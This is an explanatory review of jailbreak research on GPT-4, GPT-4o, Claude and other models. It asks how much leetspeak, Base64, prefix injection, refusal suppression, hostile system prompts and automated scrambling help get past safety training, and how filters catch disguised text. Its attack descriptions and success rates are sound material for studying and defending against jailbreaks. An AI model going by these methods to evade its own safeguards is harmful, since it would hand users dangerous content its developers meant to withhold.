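Both explanations are hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence is that prompts built on these ideas often worked. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called them a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

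Competing objectives and mismatched generalization may be two ways to write a jailbreak rather than two separate faults inside the model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) reran most of the 2023 attacks on four open models. For each effective type of jailbreak, they measured the average change it made to the model's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then subtracted that change while the model processed prompts that had previously succeeded, mostly of other types. The success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on average for every type, whereas subtracting a random change of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. Subtracting the change made by attacks based on one failure also lowered the success rate of attacks based on the other.

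### How the experiment worked

Wei and colleagues collected their data in late April and early May 2023 from GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests. Sixteen were the full set of examples that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report, and the other 16 came from Anthropic's red teaming. The companies had used such examples to inform their safety training, so getting the models to answer these requests should have been hard.

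The 30 methods included a control that sent each request unchanged. The researchers also gave each model a harmless riddle, with the answer "unicorn", under every method. If a model could not solve the riddle under a given method, its failure to answer a harmful request under that method might only mean that it had not understood the request. To limit random variation, the researchers set the models to always pick the most likely next token.

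They read and labelled the replies by hand. They counted refusals as failures. Of the remaining replies, they counted those that were both harmful and on topic as successes, and the rest as unclear. In the bread example, an apology would be a failure, a recipe would be a success, and advice on buying a breadboard would be unclear. In one real case, GPT-4 misread an encoded question about buying weapons and recommended websites for fonts.

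The labelling method can change the results greatly. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks written in less common languages in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, keyword matching gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that also judged the quality of the replies gave 2.7%. Hand labelling with an "unclear" category avoids the worst of this problem, because a confused reply does not count as a success.

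The 2023 success rates measure only whether a model complied, so a reply counted as a success may have been a poor answer. Wei and colleagues did not score accuracy, although they remarked that jailbroken replies often seemed informative and accurate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* later suggested that unusual encodings often make a model's answers worse. This effect may since have shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models on harmless science questions under 28 jailbreaks. The weakest model lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average and the strongest lost 7.7%. With leetspeak, the more capable models lost almost none.

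### The results for GPT-4 and Claude

The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered under some of the methods, with the number of requests in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Leetspeak request | 9% (3) | 0% (0) |
| Prefix injection | 22% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Refusal suppression | 25% (8) | 16% (5) |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% (11) | 38% (12) |
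| Hostile system prompt | 53% (17) | not tested |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% (18) | 66% (21) |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% (30) | 81% (26) |

The strongest combination used the three methods in the row above it and added rules about style and format, along with a request to write the answer as content for a website. Wei and colleagues also tried it on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks, to check that it did not depend on the original ones. GPT-4 answered 93% of them and Claude 87%. They did not test leetspeak on the larger set, so the evidence about leetspeak comes from 32 requests per model.

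Two further controls tested whether the wording of the simple attacks mattered. Replacing the eager opening sentence in prefix injection with "Hello!" cut GPT-4's rate from 22% to 6%. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression, so that the prompt invited the model to apologise, cut the rate from 25% to zero. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger. If the original and altered prompts were equally effective, the probability (p) of a gap at least this large would be about 0.005 for the reversed rules and about 0.15 for the changed opening (Fisher's exact test, treating the samples as independent).

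### Whether leetspeak worked on its own

The leetspeak attack disguised only the request. It replaced "a" with "@", "e" with "3", "i" with "!" and "o" with "0", and shortened a few words, such as "are" to "r". "How do I bake bread?" would become "h0w d0 ! b@k3 br3@d?"

GPT-4 answered three of the 32 harmful requests in this form and one in normal spelling. Chance could easily explain the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.61). The test is only approximate here because both methods used the same requests. The paper does not list the results for each request, which a paired test would need, but that test would be far from significant either way, with p at 0.5 if the request that succeeded in normal spelling also succeeded in leetspeak and about 0.63 if it did not.

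The gap of two is also not much larger than the experiment's ordinary variation. When Wei and colleagues fixed a typo and reran their Base64 attacks on the GPT models, the number of successes for each attack changed by at most one.

Three successes in 32 make it unlikely that leetspeak alone would work on most requests. An attack that worked half the time would succeed three or fewer times in 32 only about once in 800,000 experiments. But the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. If leetspeak had raised the true success rate from 3% to 15%, three successes in 32 would not be surprising.

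The models usually understood leetspeak well enough to recognise a forbidden request. All three solved the unicorn riddle in leetspeak. GPT-4 refused 84% of the harmful requests in leetspeak and gave an unclear reply to only 6%, and Claude refused every one. GPT-4 gave unclear replies 62% of the time when requests were in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet.

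This result counts against the idea that any disguise outside normal spelling will escape safety training. Leetspeak may be too close to ordinary English, since many words keep most of their letters, or the safety training may have included some. Wei and colleagues did not test either possibility. Ball and colleagues reran the attacks on smaller open models and got a similar result. They tried leetspeak but did not include it in their selection of effective attacks, while prefix injection succeeded between 66% and 86% of the time.

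### Disguising both the request and the answer

The experiment did not ask any model to answer in leetspeak. The nearest comparison uses Base64, a standard way to write computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, "bread" becomes "YnJlYWQ=". A person can guess what "br3@d" means but has to decode Base64 to read it.

Wei and colleagues tested input and output obfuscation separately and together. GPT-4 answered three of the harmful requests (9%) when only the request was in Base64, two (6%) when the request was normal but told it to answer in Base64, and eleven (34%) when both were in Base64.

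Encoding both the request and the answer worked better than the separate results would suggest. Used alone, the two methods unlocked at most five different requests between them, so at least six of the eleven successes with both came from requests that neither had unlocked. Chance is a less convincing explanation here than it was for leetspeak. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.03 when the combination is compared with the encoded request alone, and about 0.01 when it is compared with the encoded answer alone.

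When both the input and the output are encoded, the start of the reply may no longer resemble the plain English that would trigger a refusal partway through. Wei and colleagues gave a similar explanation and compared it to prefix injection, which also works by changing the text the model continues from. They also concluded that encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output, but the direct comparison is three successes to two, which is too close to support that ranking.

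The result also depended on the model's abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the requests under the two-way Base64 attack and could not solve the unicorn riddle in that form. GPT-4 could read Base64 but did not reliably refuse requests written in it, so it was open to an attack that the weaker model could not follow.

### What happened when methods were combined

Combining methods raised the success rate, but this does not show that the methods strengthened each other. The model might refuse a request under one method and answer it under another, so several weak methods would work on more requests than one would, even if they did not interact.

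If prefix injection, refusal suppression and two-way Base64 each had an independent chance of unlocking a request on GPT-4, at least one would succeed about 62% of the time (1 − 25/32 × 24/32 × 21/32). The combination succeeded 56% of the time, so trying the three separately might have worked just as well. On Claude, the same calculation gives 47%, and the combination succeeded 66% of the time. Prefix injection alone never worked on Claude, but the researchers did not test the combination without it, so its contribution is unknown.

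An attacker can also switch methods. Wei and colleagues found that, for all three models, at least one of 28 attacks worked on every request they tested. This measure is closer to Pliny's method of retrying and rewording than a score for a single prompt is.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found a similar rise in a smaller, later experiment, reported in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They attacked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with three methods: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm, and all three methods together succeeded in five. The table and the confidence rating also succeeded in five without the expert role. With only seven categories, even the rise from one to five has a p-value of about 0.10.

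The test most relevant to a custom GPT used a hostile system prompt. Wei and colleagues took a popular role-play jailbreak that told the model to be remorseless and ignore OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 complied with none of the 32 requests when the jailbreak was part of the user's message, but with 17 when it was the system prompt. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the position of the text mattered a great deal.

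### What this implies for GODMODE

The 2023 results make it doubtful that leetspeak alone explains how GODMODE GPT worked. Tom's Hardware reported that it seemed to work by using leetspeak, and the user in Pliny's screenshot did disguise the question. But on GPT-4, disguising the question gained at most a few extra answers by itself. Unless GPT-4o was much worse at recognising leetspeak, ordinary ChatGPT would probably have refused the same question.

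A hostile system prompt without leetspeak had made GPT-4 comply with more than half of the requests. Pliny's hidden instructions were also in the system prompt of GODMODE GPT, so they could have been mainly responsible for the jailbreak, and the leetspeak could have been partly or wholly unnecessary.

Leetspeak may still have contributed to the jailbreak. The screenshot shows it on both sides of the conversation, which the 2023 experiment did not test. An order to answer in Base64 seemed almost useless until the request was in Base64 as well. Using leetspeak on both sides might add much less, however, because the models usually recognised harmful requests in leetspeak, whereas Base64 looks nothing like English.

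The inference is weaker still for the launch-day prompt, which asked for leetspeak only in the answer. In other tests that asked GPT-4 to answer plain questions in unusual ways, the rates varied: 6% for Base64, 22% for a ban on punctuation and long words, and 34% for a JSON list of four-word strings. The rate for leetspeak answers could fall inside or outside that range.

The launch-day prompt also scripted a refusal before the real answer. The most similar prompt in the experiment was a role-play prompt that asked for a rant, then a sentence dismissing the rant, then the forbidden answer. GPT-4 answered 50% of requests under this prompt and 53% under a similar one without the rant, so the rant made no visible difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97% with the rant and 78% without it. The reversed rules that invited an apology had produced no forbidden answers from GPT-4. If Pliny's scripted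 apology helped, it was probably because the prompt demanded more text after it.

All these comparisons involve an older model. GPT-4o came out a year after the experiment, and OpenAI could have trained it on many of the published attacks. The researchers also used the models through the API, so their results don't show what any extra filters in ChatGPT would have caught.

Later work on other models doesn't settle how much disguise helps either. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested jailbreak instructions hidden in files that AI agents read, which resembles a jailbreak in a custom GPT's instructions. The average success rate was 44.8% without obfuscation, 43.4% with invisible characters added and 30.1% with phonetic respelling. But *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found obfuscation among the most consistently effective kinds of attack across seven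 models. Obfuscation covers many different disguises, so a result for one of them is weak evidence about leetspeak.

None of these experiments tested the GODMODE GPT instructions. Zhu and colleagues included a 2024 prompt named "Pliny Godmode", but it asked for a normal response followed by one with the opposite meaning, and they measured the accuracy of answers to harmless questions. At most, the 2023 evidence supports the conclusion that the hidden instructions probably mattered more than the spelling.

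### Safety mechanisms as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argued for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a model can read Base64 and its filter cannot, an attacker can use Base64 to get both the request and the answer past the filter. Each new language, cipher or format a model learns gives an attacker another option, so making the model larger without extending its safety training can make the problem worse.

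They also doubted that developers could fix the problem one attack at a time. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request under three of the four role-play attacks and all but three requests under the fourth, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It also refused the harmless unicorn riddle in some of those prompts. Yet at least one attack worked on each of the 32 requests. Attackers can also use models to find such gaps. In one method, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in a request so that the researchers could split them into pieces. This worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude.

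Rao and colleagues later formalized the argument. They define a stronger model as one that does at least as well as another at everything and better at something, and argue that the weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of the stronger one. This doesn't establish how many would escape, and a filter that missed a few rare attacks could still be very useful. In their small test, GPT-4o correctly judged all three replies from each of two weaker models but only one of its own three, which suggests that equal ability may not be enough either.

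*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, language models can be built for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof concerns specially constructed models and does not show that ordinary disguises are this hard to detect. Leetspeak is easier to detect, since GPT-4 usually recognised it in 2023.

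Parity addresses mismatched generalization better than it addresses competing objectives. A filter that can decode leetspeak can catch a disguised request, but prefix injection gets a model to answer a request it already interprets correctly. Wei and colleagues attributed this failure to the training objective, which rewards a model for staying close to its pre-training even while it learns to refuse. They suggested that a full solution might require bringing human values into pre-training instead of adding them afterwards.

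A separate filter can still help with both, because it doesn't have to follow the user's instructions. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's Sharma, Tong and colleagues moved towards parity by building filters from capable language models. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

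## Tests of obfuscated text on GPT-4o and later models

Researchers have tested disguised text on GPT-4o and newer models. Some disguises got GPT-4o to answer more than 90% of harmful requests, but the one most like leetspeak rarely worked. The studies allowed different numbers of attempts and judged success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Look-alike letters inside unusual layouts

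*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and five other models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set. The main attack put each request into a template, such as a table, a diagram written as text or a piece of code, and asked the model to fill in the blanks. A harmless version might link a box labelled "bake bread" to empty boxes for ingredients and steps. The researchers expected safety training to cover such layouts poorly because they are rare in ordinary text.

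GPT-4o also scored each reply for harm. Its scores matched human labels on 87.5% of a deliberately difficult set of replies, so the success rates are approximate. On a subset of the requests, plain questions never succeeded. On GPT-4o, the best template alone succeeded 37.7% of the time and disguised characters alone 7.5%. The 7.5% rate is close to the 9% for leetspeak on GPT-4 in 2023, though the requests and the disguise were different.

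The researchers then disguised the request inside the template. One disguise, look-alike letters, resembles leetspeak but is harder to read because it also swaps some letters for others, so "bread" becomes "d7aeb". The prompt explained each disguise with two harmless examples. The table shows the share of the 520 requests that each of three models answered, using the text diagram or list that had worked best on that model.

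| Disguise inside the template | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 37.7% | 1.4% |
| Look-alike letters | 12.9% | 4.8% | 73.3% |
| Numbers for letters | 60.2% | 56.2% | 73.5% |
| Shuffled letters | 12.5% | 27.7% | 34.4% |
| Reversed text | 53.5% | 80.8% | 3.5% |
| Computer text encoding | 25.4% | 94.6% | 1.5% |

Look-alike letters made the attack much weaker on GPT-4o and much stronger on Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o's success rate fell to between 4.0% and 7.5% in all four templates tested with them. The model may have recognised the harm or failed to decode the text. The success rates don't show which, because a refusal and a misreading both count as failures.

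The paper's headline result for GPT-4o, 94.6%, came from combining a template with an encoding that looks nothing like leetspeak. It is good evidence that GPT-4o's safety training had serious gaps. But the low rates for look-alike letters are more relevant to the GODMODE prompts, and they give little reason to think that respelling a request was enough.

### Leetspeak that GPT-4o was asked to analyse

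*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) tested leetspeak itself by placing forbidden requests written in it in the comments of a harmless computer program, which are notes for programmers that the computer ignores. Schwarz asked GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model to analyse the program, each in 100 separate conversations, between 20 August and 10 September 2025. Schwarz scored the replies against rules fixed in advance, and two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the replies.

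All three models read the leetspeak correctly every time, but none wrote code or a plan that carried out the hidden request. GPT-4o gave no such replies in 100 trials, so its true rate for this prompt was probably below 4% (95% interval, 0% to 3.7%).

The result shows that GPT-4o could understand the text despite the leetspeak. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o would have refused a direct request in leetspeak. The models never refused in this test, since they were only asked for an analysis. The 100 trials repeated the same prompt, so they measure how consistently a model handled that prompt, not how its behaviour varied across requests.

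Another of Schwarz's experiments suggests that the wording of the task mattered. Schwarz encoded an instruction in Base64, such as a harmless one to explain the risks of wheat beer. GPT-4o went beyond decoding the text in 24 of 100 trials when the prompt presented it as a riddle to decode, but never when the prompt asked for an analysis of code. The request to analyse may therefore also explain much of the zero result for leetspeak.

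In another test, GPT-4o wrote a template for a fraudulent email in 99 of 100 trials when the prompt misspelled the key word. Schwarz reports no matching trials with the correct spelling, so the test doesn't show whether the misspelling made a difference.

### Scrambled text and repeated attempts

In *Babel*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the search for a disguise that works. Their program scrambles a harmful request, embeds it in a harmless task such as translation, and adjusts the amount of scrambling based on the model's replies. They tested it on 300 requests from another standard set, HarmBench. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked by hand every reply it marked as harmful.

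The attack succeeded on 82.7% of requests to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with an average of 26 attempts per request. Random scrambling, limited to 50 attempts, succeeded on 41.3%. A method that made one attempt succeeded on 26.7%. On the other three models, *Babel*'s success rate ranged from 75.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 95.7% for Grok-3.

A request counts as answered in these figures if any attempt succeeded, so they are much higher than the success rate of a single prompt. As with retries of Pliny's prompt, if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 50 independent attempts would succeed on about 39% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An attacker with a program and an API account can easily make 50 attempts, so the cumulative rate is a fair measure of that threat, but not of what someone would get from pasting one prompt into ChatGPT.

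Repeating a harmful request can also get past refusals, even when the request is not disguised. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of a set of unchanged harmful requests and reached a success rate of 50%, as judged by a language model. Wang and colleagues report no such control for GPT-4o, so we don't know how much of their 82.7% success rate came from scrambling. But their program succeeded on twice as many requests as random scrambling did, with fewer attempts, which suggests that its other features helped.

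One of those features was the harmless task, and embedding the request in it raised the success rate on all four models when the best task was chosen. The prompt also used a form of prefix injection. *Babel* is therefore a combined attack, and its scrambling did not swap letters for digits as leetspeak does.

### The attention-head hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose that scrambling works because a model's refusals depend mostly on a few attention heads. An attention head is one of many small components in each layer of a language model that let it use information from one part of a text when it processes another. In "bake the bread until it is brown", a head might help connect "it" with "bread". They hypothesize that a few "safety heads" detect harmful meaning and trigger a refusal, and that moderate scrambling hides the meaning from those heads but not from the rest of the model.

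The researchers modeled this idea mathematically. They used BERT, an older language model, to convert the original and scrambled requests into vectors (lists of numbers), and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched (their cosine similarity). The degree of obfuscation is 1 minus that similarity, so it is zero for an unchanged request and tends to rise with more scrambling.

Each request then has two thresholds of scrambling, *a* and *b*. Below *a*, the safety heads detect the request and the model refuses. Above *b*, the model can't decode the request, so it can't give a harmful answer. A jailbreak succeeds only between the two. If random scrambling falls between them with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

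The best evidence for safety heads comes from earlier studies of open models, which the paper cites. Removing a single head from models such as Llama-2-7b-chat made harmful answers more likely, even though each head is a tiny part of the model. This is direct evidence that refusal can depend heavily on a few components. But GPT-4o may work differently, and disguising a request leaves the heads in place, whereas these studies removed them.

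Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a harmless question together with a harmful one. When they altered only a few characters of the harmful question, GPT-4o refused to answer either. As they altered more, it began to answer the harmless question again. They infer that the safety heads no longer detected the harmful question although the model still understood it. A simpler explanation for this result is that GPT-4o could no longer read the harmful question. The later successes show that GPT-4o could still read some scrambled requests, but they don't identify which components failed to detect them.

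The mathematical model also predicted how the success rate of random scrambling would grow with more attempts. For 150 requests, the predicted curve was almost exactly straight on logarithmic scales (R² = 0.998), which matches the shape found in experiments. However, the formula does not include attention heads, and a similar curve could arise whenever some requests are more likely than others to succeed on each attempt, whatever the reason. The fit is therefore some evidence for an interval but very little for safety heads.

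A better test would use an open model. Researchers could record the activity of its safety heads while it processed a scrambled request, then restore the heads' normal activity to see whether the refusal came back. *Babel* reports no such experiment, so for GPT-4o the hypothesis is plausible but largely untested.

### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

The two thresholds are useful even if the explanation based on attention heads is wrong. In 2023, GPT-4's ability to read Base64 left it open to an attack that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow. Better reading raises *b*, which widens the gap between the thresholds that an attacker can exploit. Safety training that extends to unusual text narrows this gap by raising *a*, because the model then refuses more of what it decodes.

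The change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o shows both effects. With the same diagram as the template, the success rate for the computer encoding rose from 25.4% to 94.6%, as one would expect if GPT-4o could decode more without recognising more of the harm. But the rate for look-alike letters fell from 12.9% to 4.8%. Li and colleagues also found that adding more disguises could lower the success rate. When they added a series of harmless tasks to the template and encoding that had worked on 95.6% of requests to Claude 2.0, the rate fell to 17.9%. They suggest that the prompt had become too complicated for the model to follow.

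Schwarz argues that models' ability to infer hidden requests grows faster than the safeguards against acting on them. One test spread a request for surveillance software through the letters of a harmless text. The DeepSeek model decoded it in 98 of 100 trials and wrote an outline of the software in 81. GPT-4o decoded it in 86 trials and wrote an outline in seven, while Gemini decoded it in 77 and wrote one in 11. DeepSeek's result fits the argument, but GPT-4o decoded the request more often than Gemini and acted on it slightly less often. Three models from three companies are too few to establish a trend.

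*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compared seven models with 250 attempts each. Larger models tended to be less vulnerable to jailbreaks overall, but the correlation was not statistically significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Every model gave some harmful answers to obfuscated requests. Four gave none to plain requests, so a model can appear completely safe in a test that uses only normal spelling.

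The newest models resisted fixed jailbreak methods very well in a much larger test. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six such methods, including Base64, character ciphers and role play, to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and at least four had to agree. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success came from a different request, the six methods together would have worked on only about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8.

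Franco gives no separate rate for leetspeak, but leetspeak is easy to read, so it probably did not do much better than this. The cause of the low rates is less clear, because Franco reached the models through a hosted service, and separate filters may have stopped some attempts that the models would have answered. Both models were more vulnerable when another model rewrote the prompts in response to their replies. The most successful attack of this kind worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5.

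Newer versions also did not always resist better. A single persuasive rewording worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 but on 7.6% of those to its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Franco did not try the fixed disguises on that version.

Encoding and obfuscation also did comparatively badly in the human red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). They succeeded in 9.4% of the dialogues that used them, the lowest rate among seven families of attack. The highest rate was 17.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

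### Whether reasoning closes the gap

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This could make it safer, because the model might translate a disguised request into normal spelling and then recognise that it should refuse. The steps could also help the model better answer disguised requests that it doesn't refuse.

There is good evidence for the second effect. Zhu and colleagues measured how their 28 jailbreaks, mostly ciphers, affected Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Without it, the jailbreaks reduced average accuracy on difficult science questions from 85.9% to 70.9%. With thinking set to its maximum, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%.

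Reasoning clearly helps models read disguised text, but these studies don't show whether it also makes them refuse harmful requests more often. The experiment used only harmless questions. Franco's low success rates don't settle this either, because that study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a model to reason may partly suppress its existing safety mechanisms.

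### How accurate the disguised answers are

Researchers call the performance a model loses under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". Zhu and colleagues calculated it as the drop in accuracy under the jailbreak divided by the normal accuracy. On the same science questions, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a tax of about 39%.

Weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. In transcripts from three models, decoding success was strongly correlated with answering correctly (r = 0.79). Jailbreaks that added more tokens also reduced performance more, while the strangeness of the text had no clear effect of its own. This fits the very small performance loss that capable models showed with leetspeak, which changes characters without making the text much longer.

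Only the question was in leetspeak in that experiment, while the launch-day prompt required a long answer in leetspeak. Writing leetspeak may be harder than reading it. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models reasoned poorly in cipher even when they could translate the cipher accurately. GPT-4o did not work through a problem in normal text before replying, so it had to work out its answers while writing them in leetspeak.

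Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out longer biology tasks with tools. Its score fell by 40% on average across nine jailbreaks, but by only 1.7% under ROT13. The model often reverted to plain text when told to stay in cipher, so the test probably understates how much the score would fall if the model wrote entirely in cipher.

These results make it plausible that GODMODE's answers were less reliable than ordinary GPT-4o's, but they don't show by how much. For each jailbreak, the researchers also tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, so someone using Pliny's prompt for the first time would probably have done worse.

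### Whether the original GPT-4o is still available

To find out what leetspeak contributed on launch day, researchers would need to run Pliny's published prompt on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with and without the demand for leetspeak. Results from later versions are weaker evidence because OpenAI may have changed the safety training. *Babel* used the November 2024 version, while Schwarz used the general name "gpt-4o", which can refer to different versions over time.

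Developers could call the May version through the API for more than two years. OpenAI announced in an email, which users posted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, that it would shut this version down on 23 October 2026. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* four days later that OpenAI had shut down old GPT-4 and o1 versions as planned. The May version of GPT-4o is no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so it is almost certainly unavailable through the standard API. OpenAI says that developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model.

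The August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o are due to remain available until 14 January 2027. Researchers could still run the launch-day test on them, but they could not test GODMODE GPT, whose instructions remain hidden.

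## Filters that can read disguised text

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model refused disguised requests. A separate filter can stop a request or reply that the model would have let through, but only if the filter can read the disguised text. Suppose a forum bans bread recipes and a user posts "B4k3 f14t br34d w1th 410 g 0f f10ur", which means "Bake flat bread with 410 g of flour". Some filters would read this post easily, but others would miss it.

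### Keyword lists and restored spelling

A list of banned words such as "bake", "bread" and "flour" misses the post, because none of them appears in it letter for letter. The forum could instead restore normal spelling before checking the post against the list, a step called normalisation. A simple normaliser uses a fixed table that turns 4 into "a", 3 into "e" and 0 into "o".

The digit 1 is ambiguous because leetspeak uses it for both "i" and "l". If the table turns 1 into "i", the post becomes "Bake fiat bread with aio g of fiour". If it turns 1 into "l", the post becomes "Bake flat bread wlth alo g of flour". The list catches "bread" either way, but a list that banned only "flour" would miss the post if 1 became "i". The post contains four 1s, so a more thorough program could try all 16 readings (2⁴) and look up each word in a dictionary. This would resolve "with" and "flour" but not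 "f14t", since "fiat" and "flat" are both words.

Both versions also garbled the quantity, 410. A normaliser can leave free-standing numbers alone, but product codes mix letters and digits as leetspeak does. If someone asks where to buy a fan for a BR34D oven, the normaliser turns the model number into "bread" and the forum blocks the question.

Normalisation can still be a useful first step. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov reported in *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) that their normaliser restored classifiers' usual performance on altered text with little computation. They tested it on detecting hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also recommended retraining classifiers to deal with changes in meaning. A normaliser can't help if the user writes "loaf" instead of "bread", because the spelling is already normal.

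Another method that takes little compute looks for signs of disguise without decoding the text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. If a tokenizer keeps "bread" whole but splits "br34d" into three pieces, the average falls from 5 characters per token to about 1.7. This check could flag the forum post without working out what each 1 stands for. However, it doesn't identify the post's subject, so it would probably flag a joke in leetspeak too.

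### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a bread recipe that contains no word on the list. Whether it recognises leetspeak depends on those examples. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech detection, pointed out that a classifier working with whole words can't recognise leetspeak spellings that were missing from its training data. The paper predicted that training on leetspeak would solve much of the problem, since simple leetspeak follows fixed rules.

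In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a small Polish classifier with 124 million weights on text that included leetspeak. They tested it on 520 prompts written to get past safeguards and measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches more harmful text with fewer false alarms, averaged over five categories of harm. The classifier scored 0.496 in normal spelling and 0.415 in leetspeak. Normalising the leetspeak first raised the score to 0.471, recovering about 70% of the loss. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the substitutions that their normaliser reversed.

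On the forum, a classifier trained this way would have a reasonable chance of catching the bread post, and a better one after normalisation. A slightly different disguise might still defeat it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact filter tested on Russian text. An early version was trained on requests typed as if with the wrong keyboard layout, but six letters were substituted differently in the test, and the filter missed 67.5% of the harmful requests disguised this way. After the developers matched the substitutions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. They made several changes at once, so correcting the six letters may not explain the whole improvement.

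Disguised text also caused more false alarms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* wrongly flagged 13.9% of altered harmless requests, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. A filter trained to treat strange spelling as suspicious can penalise people for typos and jokes.

Widely used filters also have trouble with disguised text. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial and open guard models. On average, 95% of jailbreaks passed as harmless when digits replaced letters, compared with about 5% in normal spelling. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past a filter.

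### Filters built on capable language models

A filter built on a capable language model can use context to work out that "f14t" before "br34d" means "flat", that "410" before "g" is a quantity, and that "BR34D" before "oven" is a model number. It would probably catch the recipe and allow the question about the fan.

These filters still make mistakes. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), disguising Chinese characters lowered the moderation accuracy of 12 language models by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The filters also cost more to run than a word list because a second language model has to read the conversation.

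Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow or block. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of household chemicals and blocked help with acquiring restricted ones.

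The researchers then produced training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The researchers transformed the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the system prompt and adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
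4. They added ordinary harmless conversations, written by contractors, to reduce false alarms.

Classifiers generally did better with more training data and more kinds of transformation. Including the harmless categories improved attack detection by over 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms. Without them, a classifier has little basis for telling a dangerous chemistry question from a school one.

The researchers withheld some details for security, and they don't mention leetspeak in their summary of the transformations. But they trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation. Its instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the subject, and any text too disguised to understand. Leetspeak is borderline under these instructions because the model already knows it and most people can read it.

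### Checking a leetspeak answer

Pliny's launch-day prompt disguised only the answer, so once the request passed any input filter and the model complied, only an output filter could stop the reply. A keyword filter would have missed it, because the reply contained an apology, a decorated divider and disguised text, with no banned words to match.

An output filter that waits until the answer is finished can judge the whole text, so later words may clarify an unclear one near the beginning. But the user also has to wait, unless the product shows the answer first and withdraws it later, as with the strict filters that Pliny found hardest to beat. By then the user may have read or copied it.

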